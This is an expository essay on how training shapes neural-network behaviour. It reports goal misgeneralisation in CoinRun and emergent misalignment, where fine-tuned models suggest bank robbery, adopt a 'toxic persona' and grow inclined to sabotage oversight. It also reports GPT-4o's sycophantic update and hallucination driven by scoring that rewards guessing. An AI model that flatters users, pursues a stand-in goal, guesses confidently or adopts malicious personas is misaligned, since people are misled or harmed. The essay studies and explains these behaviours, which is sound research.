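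Hempel's problem with the heart looks less serious if we describe the heart's job in full. It has to move blood, but it also has to grow while it is already working, speed up when the animal runs, and last a lifetime. Suppose there are 1,000 possible pumps and each of these three further demands rules out nine in ten. If the demands are independent, they leave

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$$

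pump. If the same 900 pumps fail all three, 100 are left. So a longer list of demands helps only to the extent that the demands exclude different candidates, and we would have to find that out by studying pumps.

Cao and Yamins admit that their principle is a tautology. It also doesn't imply that the remaining solutions will resemble one another, since a small set can contain very different things. It is a factual question whether they do, and Cao and Yamins's best evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained networks to recognise objects in photographs and compared the networks' internal activity with that of neurons in monkeys. The networks predicted the neurons' responses well, although they weren't trained on those responses. Untrained networks and shallower ones did significantly worse, as did layers matched with the wrong part of the brain.

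This is good evidence that learning the task made the networks more like the brain, but weaker evidence that the task would force *any* successful system into the same form. Engineers built the best networks to win image-recognition contests, but as Cao and Yamins note, the engineers had inherited a layered design from researchers who took ideas from the brain decades earlier. Some of the likeness was therefore present before training. The untrained networks matched the neurons less well, which helps to separate the effect of learning the task from that of the inherited design.

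Cao and Yamins also acknowledge that a structure may be universal in nature because only one of several workable solutions ever arose. In that case, the task doesn't explain why we see that structure instead of another. They recommend studying networks trained on difficult, realistic tasks, since a simplified task allows solutions that would fail in the real world.

Their argument suggests when we can expect to predict behaviour from training. Predicting the next word across the whole internet is very demanding, and models that do it well may need to have much in common. But training can be demanding in most respects and still leave one important aspect of their behaviour undetermined.

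### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The rest of the level varied so much that a network couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

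In tests on levels with the coin in random places, the networks still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something that only coincided with the rewarded goal in training.

In training, a network that sought the coin would have earned the same reward as one that ran to the right. The coin caused the reward, much as food kept Fodor's frogs alive, but both ways of playing led to the coin. Even a complete record of the rewards would not have been enough to determine which one the network had learned, so Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out.

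Even "it runs to the right" was only one of the explanations left. The networks might have been heading for the wall where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached this wall, it kept going. (The part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values at the wall, so one training process had produced two different stand-ins for the coin.)

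The networks got the coin slightly more often than a player would if the coin were invisible. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, the network got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline player. The small difference may have come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 per cent score might well have concluded that the network was trying to get the coin.

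Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is easier to learn. This is plausible, but they give no way to measure ease of learning before training. They also say that their two main conditions, varied training and a goal that coincides with the intended one, don't guarantee that a network will learn the stand-in. In another experiment, they trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. They could explain this by saying that colour influenced the network more than shape did, but if it had gone for the red line, they could have said the reverse.

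They could predict what would fix the problem, however. If some training levels have the coin elsewhere, running to the right no longer earns full reward, so the training is more demanding in exactly the respect that it had left open. Networks did much better at going for the coin when only 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. That is surprisingly few. If a network that ignores the coin still gets it in about 59 per cent of such levels, the change costs it

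$$0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.008,$$

or less than 1 per cent of its reward. A very small difference in reward was enough to change what the networks learned to do.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins at random in only the last fifth of each training level, and the network could still find coins anywhere. So the reward for getting the coin does help explain why that network seeks coins, but only because training also included levels in which running to the end wasn't enough to earn it.

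### From insecure code to robbing banks

The CoinRun networks did something that had earned reward in training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case. They further trained models including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant, on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

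They also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to cause the effect, and the assistant's apparent reason for writing them also mattered.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. After training on bad advice about cars, the model, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers in the same areas did not cause such behaviour. Subtly wrong answers made the model slightly more misaligned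 than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues call the effect surprising because we would describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", and the first description gives no reason to expect the second. This is a good reason, but they gave it when they already knew the result. As evidence that experts could not have foreseen it, we would want forecasts that those experts wrote before the experiment.

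Loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment. The idea appears in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs*. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of it on a GPT-4o model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had little safety training to lose. Before it was fine-tuned on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 7 per cent of their test questions, and only in a few narrow areas. Afterwards it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model did after the same fine-tuning.

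### Characters instead of rewards

Wang and colleagues proposed that the models had learned to play malicious characters long before anyone trained them on bad code. Text on the internet includes the speech of many villains, and a model can't predict what a villain will say next without learning something about how villains talk. If further training makes the model respond more like a villain, the model should also show the villain's other habits.

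A rough calculation shows how this could happen quickly. Suppose that a model's answers come from either a helpful character or a malicious one, at odds of 1,000 to 1, and that the malicious one is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code. Anyone who saw three independent examples of such code and updated the odds would arrive at

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10^3 = 1,$$

or even odds that the author was malicious. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, and 6,000 examples of bad code aren't independent evidence about one author. But we can see why a model that has learned about characters might change in general and not just in how it writes code.

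Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, picked out the 1,000 whose activity had grown most, and turned these up or down to see how the model's behaviour changed. Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment. Turning up the most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, while turning it down made the misaligned models better behaved.

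This feature was also useful for prediction. It was active in all the misaligned models studied, and it sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the models' answers did. Training a misaligned model on as few as 200 harmless examples suppressed the bad behaviour, which would be surprising if the model had completely lost its tendency to behave well.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for giving inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. The model had no examples of bad answers to copy, only scores for its own answers. They think this suggests that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the reward drew on something that the model already represented. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

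Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for texts connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

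For some purposes, this kind of explanation competes with one that cites reward. It would be wrong to say that a model recommends bank robbery because training rewarded such advice, since the car advice used in training didn't mention banks. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the villain's other habits, as byproducts, but not selection *for* them.

But the two explanations can be combined. The further training explains why the villain became more prominent, and the imitation of human writing explains what else the villain says. Imitation also comes from training pressure, because pretraining strengthened whatever helped the network predict text, including text by and about unpleasant people. The disagreement is mostly over which stage of training explains the bad advice. This matters in practice because a developer who looked only at the rewards from the last stage would find nothing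 that favoured advice to rob banks.

The explanation from characters is still too flexible. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in these examples. But if even these examples count as showing malign intent, it is hard to say beforehand which harmless-looking data would not.

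The results with real data are also mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Data written by people made models broadly misaligned only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to start with. Knowing that models can imitate villains isn't enough to predict which training will make them do so.

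### Changing the training

Tan and colleagues tested their explanation by putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each training example of insecure code. After training, they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions. The model still wrote insecure code, but it was much less misaligned than one trained on the same code without the instruction. They call this method inoculation prompting.

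It sounds perverse to make a model better behaved by telling it to be evil. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. We can see roughly how this works from the formula for the loss. For a network that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is

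$$\frac{\partial\,(-\ln p)}{\partial\,\text{score}} = p - 1.$$

If the model gives the next token in a bad example a probability of 0.01, the push on that token's score is 0.99, but the push falls to 0.1 if the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9. Because the instruction already produces most of the behaviour, the model's general tendencies need to change much less.

An instruction added to the training data can keep a model from picking up one habit while it still learns another. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on this data alone picked up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training data and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model answered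 in Spanish with normal capitalization.

Tan and colleagues tested whether any unusual instruction during training would prevent misalignment, since the model might learn to misbehave only when that instruction is present. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a very similar prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not. The instruction's meaning therefore mattered, not just its presence.

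In another test, a smaller model learned that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. An instruction that relied on these invented facts worked as an inoculation after the model had learned them, but not before. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the instruction's wording was the same both times and only what the model had learned about it differed.

The explanation also predicts that an instruction that brings out more of the bad behaviour before training should prevent more of it afterwards. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found this pattern. Researchers can therefore test instructions on the original model and choose a promising one before training.

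*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to prevent emergent misalignment often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because models not yet trained on the bad data refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten versions of one instruction, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." If Tan and colleagues are right, a safer starting model may be harder to inoculate because it refuses to behave badly when told to.

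Inoculation doesn't remove all of the bad behaviour either. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that instruction wasn't used in training and mentions nothing malicious beyond the code. They say they can't fully explain this. The idea that training had less to change doesn't obviously predict it, so some of the bad behaviour seems to have survived in a form that ordinary questions don't reveal.

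These experiments help explain Betley and colleagues' educational examples. If a student asks for insecure code in order to study it, the request already explains why the assistant writes it. Tan and colleagues think the educational setting works as a kind of inoculation, and in their tests, models trained on it behaved similarly to inoculated ones. Betley and colleagues had made the comparison before anyone proposed inoculation, so this explanation came after the fact. But the same idea had passed tests on Spanish, capitals and invented facts, which makes the explanation stronger than it would be on its own.

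Experiments like these can show that something in the training made a difference, whereas a plausible story shows only that it could have. For example, insecure code might make a model malicious because it suggests a malicious author, or because flawed examples make a model worse at everything. Both explanations are easy to believe and fit the original result, but they imply different results if the flaws stay and the apparent motive changes. The educational examples test this, and they count against the second explanation.

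The timing of an intervention also affects what it can show. Wang and colleagues turned a feature up or down in a finished model, which showed its causal role but not how it arose. Moving CoinRun's coin during training or adding an instruction to the training examples changes the model's history, so it can show what in that history mattered. Even then, a change that works for one model may not explain another. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing the preference data stopped answers from growing longer in one case but not in another.

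These experiments tested the link between emergent misalignment and villains in pretraining text less directly. Vetter and colleagues found stories about villains that match the features, but a feature could match these stories even if the network had learned it mainly from insults or arguments on forums. A stronger test would be to remove the stories from the pretraining data, train a new model, and see whether training it further on bad code still makes it malicious.

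## 2022–2026: evidence from training records and repeated runs

Researchers can learn what mattered in a model's history by changing its training. They can also save copies of the network as it trains and examine them later, or repeat the training with different random numbers.

### Structures left over from early training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra compared researchers who study only finished networks with naturalists before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans believed that a small bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest felt honoured and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. This story fits what anyone can see at the nest, and becomes implausible only when you ask how cuckoos and their hosts came to behave this way.

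Saphra thinks researchers tell similar stories when they find a tidy structure in a trained network, though the structure may be only a side effect of training or a leftover, like the human tailbone. She grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution and that observation alone cannot establish causes. She proposes that researchers who analyse a finished network repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, the copies saved during training.

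Saphra's later essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how biologists settled a dispute of this kind. Each female tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with her own pattern of swirls and speckles. European scientists thought the patterns were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a bird tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Both explanations rely on selection and fit the eggs. But when other host species spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lost their intricate markings. This counts against camouflage, provided that predators on the islands still hunted for eggs by sight.

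Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a network structure that mattered early and hardly at all later. They studied the units in image classifiers that favour one class, and scored each unit's selectivity by

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is its average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to everything else. A unit that responds three times as strongly to cats as to other images scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

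Training lasted 90 epochs, or passes through the images. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, though not to zero. Ranadive and colleagues then added a strong penalty for selectivity in those layers. The network was significantly less accurate throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but did almost as well as a network with no penalty when it began after one to five epochs.

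The selective units in the finished network therefore probably exist because of what happened in the first epoch, not because of anything they do now. They resemble the vacuoles of Cummins's marine protozoans, if those protozoans descend from freshwater cells that needed vacuoles.

The result also qualifies what Saphra told Quanta Magazine, that image classifiers improve when researchers stop selective units from forming. A weak penalty made little difference no matter when it began, but a strong one at the start did harm. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered over 20 or more epochs, so the early selectivity helped but wasn't essential. They don't know how it helps. The first epoch may also simply be a bad time to disturb a network. Other researchers have found that wrongly labelled images early in training do lasting damage too.

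### What checkpoints can show

Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see when a behaviour appears and what changes just before it. To learn whether the behaviour depends on that earlier change, they have to block the change and train again.

The *Parable* describes a case from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT's attention heads control which other words it draws on when it processes a given word. Some heads link a verb to its subject or object. In fully trained models, removing these heads did more damage than removing others, so they seemed important.

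A comparison of 25 finished models, the MultiBERTs, suggested otherwise. Researchers had trained them with the same settings but different random numbers. The models with more of this grammatical structure were no better at grammar or at filling in words.

Angelica Chen, Saphra and others then retrained BERT and tracked it from the start of training. About 20,000 steps in, the structure appeared abruptly and the loss dropped. Scores on a grammar test jumped immediately afterwards. The model's grammar stayed poor when they suppressed the structure, and improved sooner when they encouraged the structure to form earlier.

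This is strong evidence that the structure led to the grammar, because the researchers could both prevent the improvement and make it happen earlier. The 25 finished models may have been too alike to show the connection. The structure didn't help at every stage, though, since suppressing it briefly at the start of training produced a better final model.

### The formation of induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in a text. If a story has mentioned "Marguerite Okafor" once, a model with induction heads will predict "Okafor" the next time "Marguerite" appears, even if that name never appeared in its training data.

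This takes two heads in successive layers. The earlier head attaches to each token information about the token before it, so "Okafor" carries a label meaning "preceded by Marguerite". When "Marguerite" appears again, the later head finds the token with that label and copies it.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced how these heads form in a 2022 study. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain how they measured a model's ability to use earlier text, by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, gives the results for the 34 models in the study. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Then, in every model with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly to about 0.4. Since the loss is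 $-\ln p$, the extra text now multiplied the probability of the right token by about

$$e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$$

on average, compared with at most 1.16 before. The change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period as the induction heads.

The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models, which can't place one head after another, never showed this improvement. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text and deeper models learned to do so sooner, so the lack of this information had been limiting the ability.

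Training pressure explains why induction heads persist, since copying repeated names and phrases lowers the loss. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite later work in which models relied on them less for a task once they had memorised the task.

The study also doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the jump. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all work of this kind, researchers analyse the finished mechanism and then search earlier checkpoints for signs of it. Someone watching a new model train wouldn't yet know which signs to look for.

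### Running the training again

Researchers can't learn from the checkpoints of a single run whether the same thing would happen in another, so they repeat the training with a different random seed, the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices. The seed determines the network's initial weights and usually the order of the training data. Changing it lets them replay training, much as Lenski's group replayed evolution from frozen bacteria.

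The MultiBERTs were an early collection of repeated runs, but only five of the 25 came with intermediate checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) brought the number of runs to ten for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and released 154 checkpoints for every run.

Models of the same size trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy and began to answer better than chance at about step 1,000. Only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were at the largest size, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

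The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs by

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On multiple-choice science questions, $\kappa$ settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree on a quarter of four-option questions by chance, this means that they agreed on about 62 per cent. Some of the disagreement may be guesswork, since a model that doesn't know the answer still has to pick one. Even so, someone who knew everything about the training except the seed could predict a model's score much better than its answer to a particular question.

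When a trait appears in every run, we can rule out a lucky seed as the explanation, but training may not have favoured the trait for its own effects, because byproducts also recur. Repeated runs separate the effects of the training set-up from those of chance, but we still need experiments to find out which part of the set-up was responsible.

### Capabilities that appear in only some runs

Whether a model can do something sometimes depends on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of networks that succeeded grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network at each size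 might have seen a sudden leap and concluded that the ability needs a network of exactly that size.

Critics have argued that such leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Such scoring can produce leaps, but Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a score that changes smoothly.

They also tested real language models. To avoid the cost of training from scratch, they took two finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. A model that guesses among four options scores 25 per cent, and one that hasn't learned to answer in the required format scores about zero.

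| Weights in the model | Share of questions in the training text | Accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | mostly near zero |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | one group near zero, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | more than 20% | all around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | all around 25% or more |

Hardly any of the smaller models learned the format when the training mixture contained few questions, and all of them did when it contained enough. Between these extremes, training determined how likely a model was to learn the format, and the random seed determined whether it did. If one of these in-between models answers correctly, we can say that training on questions made this possible, and perhaps likely, but not that it was bound to happen. Jeffrey thought we should explain the outcome of any chance process this way, and we can test the explanation by counting how many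 runs succeed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the PolyPythias checkpoints to find out when emergent abilities appear. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do it, but some smaller models never did. The successful runs learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

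The ability appeared abruptly, between two consecutive checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint and inserted them into the earlier one. The earlier network could then do most of what the later one could, because it already had everything else it needed.

They then designed a simpler task to study why some runs learn the right pattern sooner. The network was given 16 binary digits and had to produce a new row of digits, each determined by just three of the originals. Networks with different seeds learned the new digits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right digits, learning was smooth and almost instant, so most of the difficulty lay in finding which digits to use. Networks with more heads did better, perhaps because each head searches separately. If this is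 also true of language models, it would help explain why larger ones succeed more reliably.

A seed's effects follow from numbers we could write down, so it isn't random in the way radioactive decay is. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a trained network's output into contributions from every training example, at every step, through every weight. For three small networks, the contributions added up to exactly the decisions the networks made. But we can have a complete account of one run and still not know what would have happened with another seed. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers who trace behaviour to training data often confuse explaining one run with knowing what would happen in others.

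### The 2026 calls for a science of training

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues argue that AI developers too often wait for a model to misbehave and then patch it. They want researchers to predict a model's properties from its training, then to correct runs that are going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the intended properties.

They take Darwin as a model. In 1862 he saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that there must be a moth with a tongue to match. Someone found it more than four decades later. Although the moth already existed, this was a prediction in Douglas's sense because it was about something Darwin didn't yet know.

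Researchers predicted that AI models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments showed no effect of order, but later ones with better methods did. Biderman and colleagues present this as good practice, and it may be, but researchers who improve their methods only when a result disappoints them will confirm too many of their ideas.

They also warn that a curve fitted to past runs may predict the next run without explaining it, much as Koplik spots predict a fever.

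Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic about theory but give it a narrower aim. They point out that we know the rule that changes the weights and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. They expect a theory like those in physics, which would make exact, testable predictions about averages and leave out most of the detail.

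Researchers can already use smaller models to predict a large model's pretraining loss quite accurately. Barez and colleagues also describe a method that uses small models to forecast whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have a given ability. But even if the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for succeeded completely, we might not be able to use it to predict that a particular chatbot would ramble about library opening hours.

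Some researchers doubt that any theory is possible because they think networks are too complicated and training is too random. Biderman and colleagues answer that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to deal with random processes. This is a good answer where we can observe many cases, as geneticists usually can.

### One run at the frontier

Developers of the largest models seldom have many training runs to compare. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and even more rarely share multiple training runs of a large model. Researchers have trained a seven-billion-weight model ten times, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, those checkpoints aren't public. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights.

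Even ten runs leave a lot of room for chance. If a behaviour appears in every one, its true rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, because

$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05,$$

so a run of ten would happen about one time in 20. With a single run, the same standard allows any rate down to 5 per cent. A developer who trains a model once and finds that it flatters people can't tell from that run whether the training nearly always produces flattery or seldom does.

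Larger models have been more consistent between runs on the tasks researchers have tried, but those tasks were easy. Even when models are very large, every run may learn to repeat a sequence while only some runs learn a much harder skill. We know even less about whether habits like flattery vary between runs. Developers could repeat only the last stage of training, which costs far less than starting again, but this wouldn't reveal chance effects of pretraining, which all the repeats would share.

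## 2025–2026: explanations given after deployed models misbehaved

Developers can seldom repeat the training of their largest models, but they still have to explain why a released model misbehaved. They have the reward scores, training data and user ratings, which outsiders rarely see. They also have a reputation to protect, and an explanation that blames a training signal can be as easy to invent as the adaptive stories that Gould and Lewontin criticized. For each diagnosis we can ask what behaviour people saw, which training signal the developer blamed, what evidence connected the two, and whether the developer could have foreseen the behaviour.

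### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and much preferred OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

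According to the longer account, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It thought the new signal had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

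Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.3 less than a plain one on the main signal and 0.5 more on user feedback. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, flattery changes the reward by

$$-0.3\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w = 0.8\,w - 0.3.$$

This is slightly negative when $w$ is 0.3 and slightly positive when $w$ is 0.4, so a small change in the weights can switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. To predict the switch, OpenAI would have had to measure how each signal scored flattery.

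The timing is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. But OpenAI removed all the changes at once when it restored the old model, so the rollback couldn't show which of them mattered. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and reported no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal. The main reason to blame that signal in particular is that it's the kind of signal that would reward flattery.

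OpenAI could have foreseen the danger of sycophancy, though not its extent. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI did try the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they were a poor check on a model that had just been trained to earn those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

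### Confident falsehoods and exam marks

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which people call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute hallucination to two parts of the way developers make models.

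The first is pretraining. A network can learn spelling from its regularities, but nothing about a stranger's name reveals his birthday. Some birthdays never appear in the training data, and we can estimate how many from the number that appear exactly once. If $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, and each question has $E$ possible wrong answers, then with high probability

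$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates for each person, $s = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0$, the model must get at least 18 per cent of such questions wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

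Kalai and Vempala had published an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Lawyers had already been fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases by then, so the theory came after the behaviour. But it also implied that models should make more mistakes about facts that appear only once in their training data, which researchers could check. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work has largely confirmed this.

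Models are known for inventing references, which is hard for the theory to explain. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues reply that their formula gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They may be right, but this makes the theory harder to refute, because they can attribute any errors above the minimum to a different cause.

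They also had to explain why falsehoods survive the later training that is supposed to remove them. Their answer is that most tests of language models give one mark for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.3 marks from guessing and 0 from abstaining. If a wrong answer costs $L$ marks, a guess is worth

$$0.3 - 0.7\,L,$$

which stays positive until $L$ reaches $3/7$, or about 0.43. If a wrong answer costs a full mark, guessing loses 0.4 marks on average.

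Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100 and are 30 per cent sure of each of the other 40. A model that guesses those 40 will get about 72 right and 28 wrong, while one that abstains will get 60 right and none wrong. The guesser is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a mark, it scores about 44 and the abstainer scores 60. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

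However, public test scores can affect a model only through developers, who use them to choose training data, methods and which models to release. The test itself doesn't change the model's weights, so this kind of selection is closer to breeding than to gradient descent. To confirm the explanation, we would need evidence that developers had passed over more cautious models because those models scored worse.

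The 2026 article shows that developers would have had a reason to do this. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 per cent to 14 per cent, but also reduced its correct answers from 49 per cent to 42 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution. But developers don't have to follow the scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, although it is slightly less accurate on these questions than the older o4-mini, which gets more than three quarters of them wrong.

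The article also reports a test in which the models knew the marking scheme. All four were told that abstaining would earn 75 or 90 per cent of a mark, equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 marks for a mistake. They still answered too often, and would have scored better by never answering. So the models were not simply working out which choice would earn the most marks. They may have overestimated how much they knew, or answered out of a habit from training.

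### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

Other researchers tested the effect of scoring by building it into the training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained small open models to answer factual questions by reinforcement learning, and changed only the reward. Under one rule, a correct answer earned 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earned −1. Under the other, "I don't know" earned 0. These are the average results on four tests for a Llama model with eight billion weights that couldn't look anything up:

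| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| "I don't know" scored as a mistake | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| "I don't know" scored above a mistake | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The training program samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under the first rule, "I don't know" never scores higher than a wrong answer, and it becomes less likely whenever another answer in the group is correct. This is much better evidence than the survey of tests, because only the scoring rule changed. It shows that such scoring can make a model guess, but not that it did so in any released chatbot.

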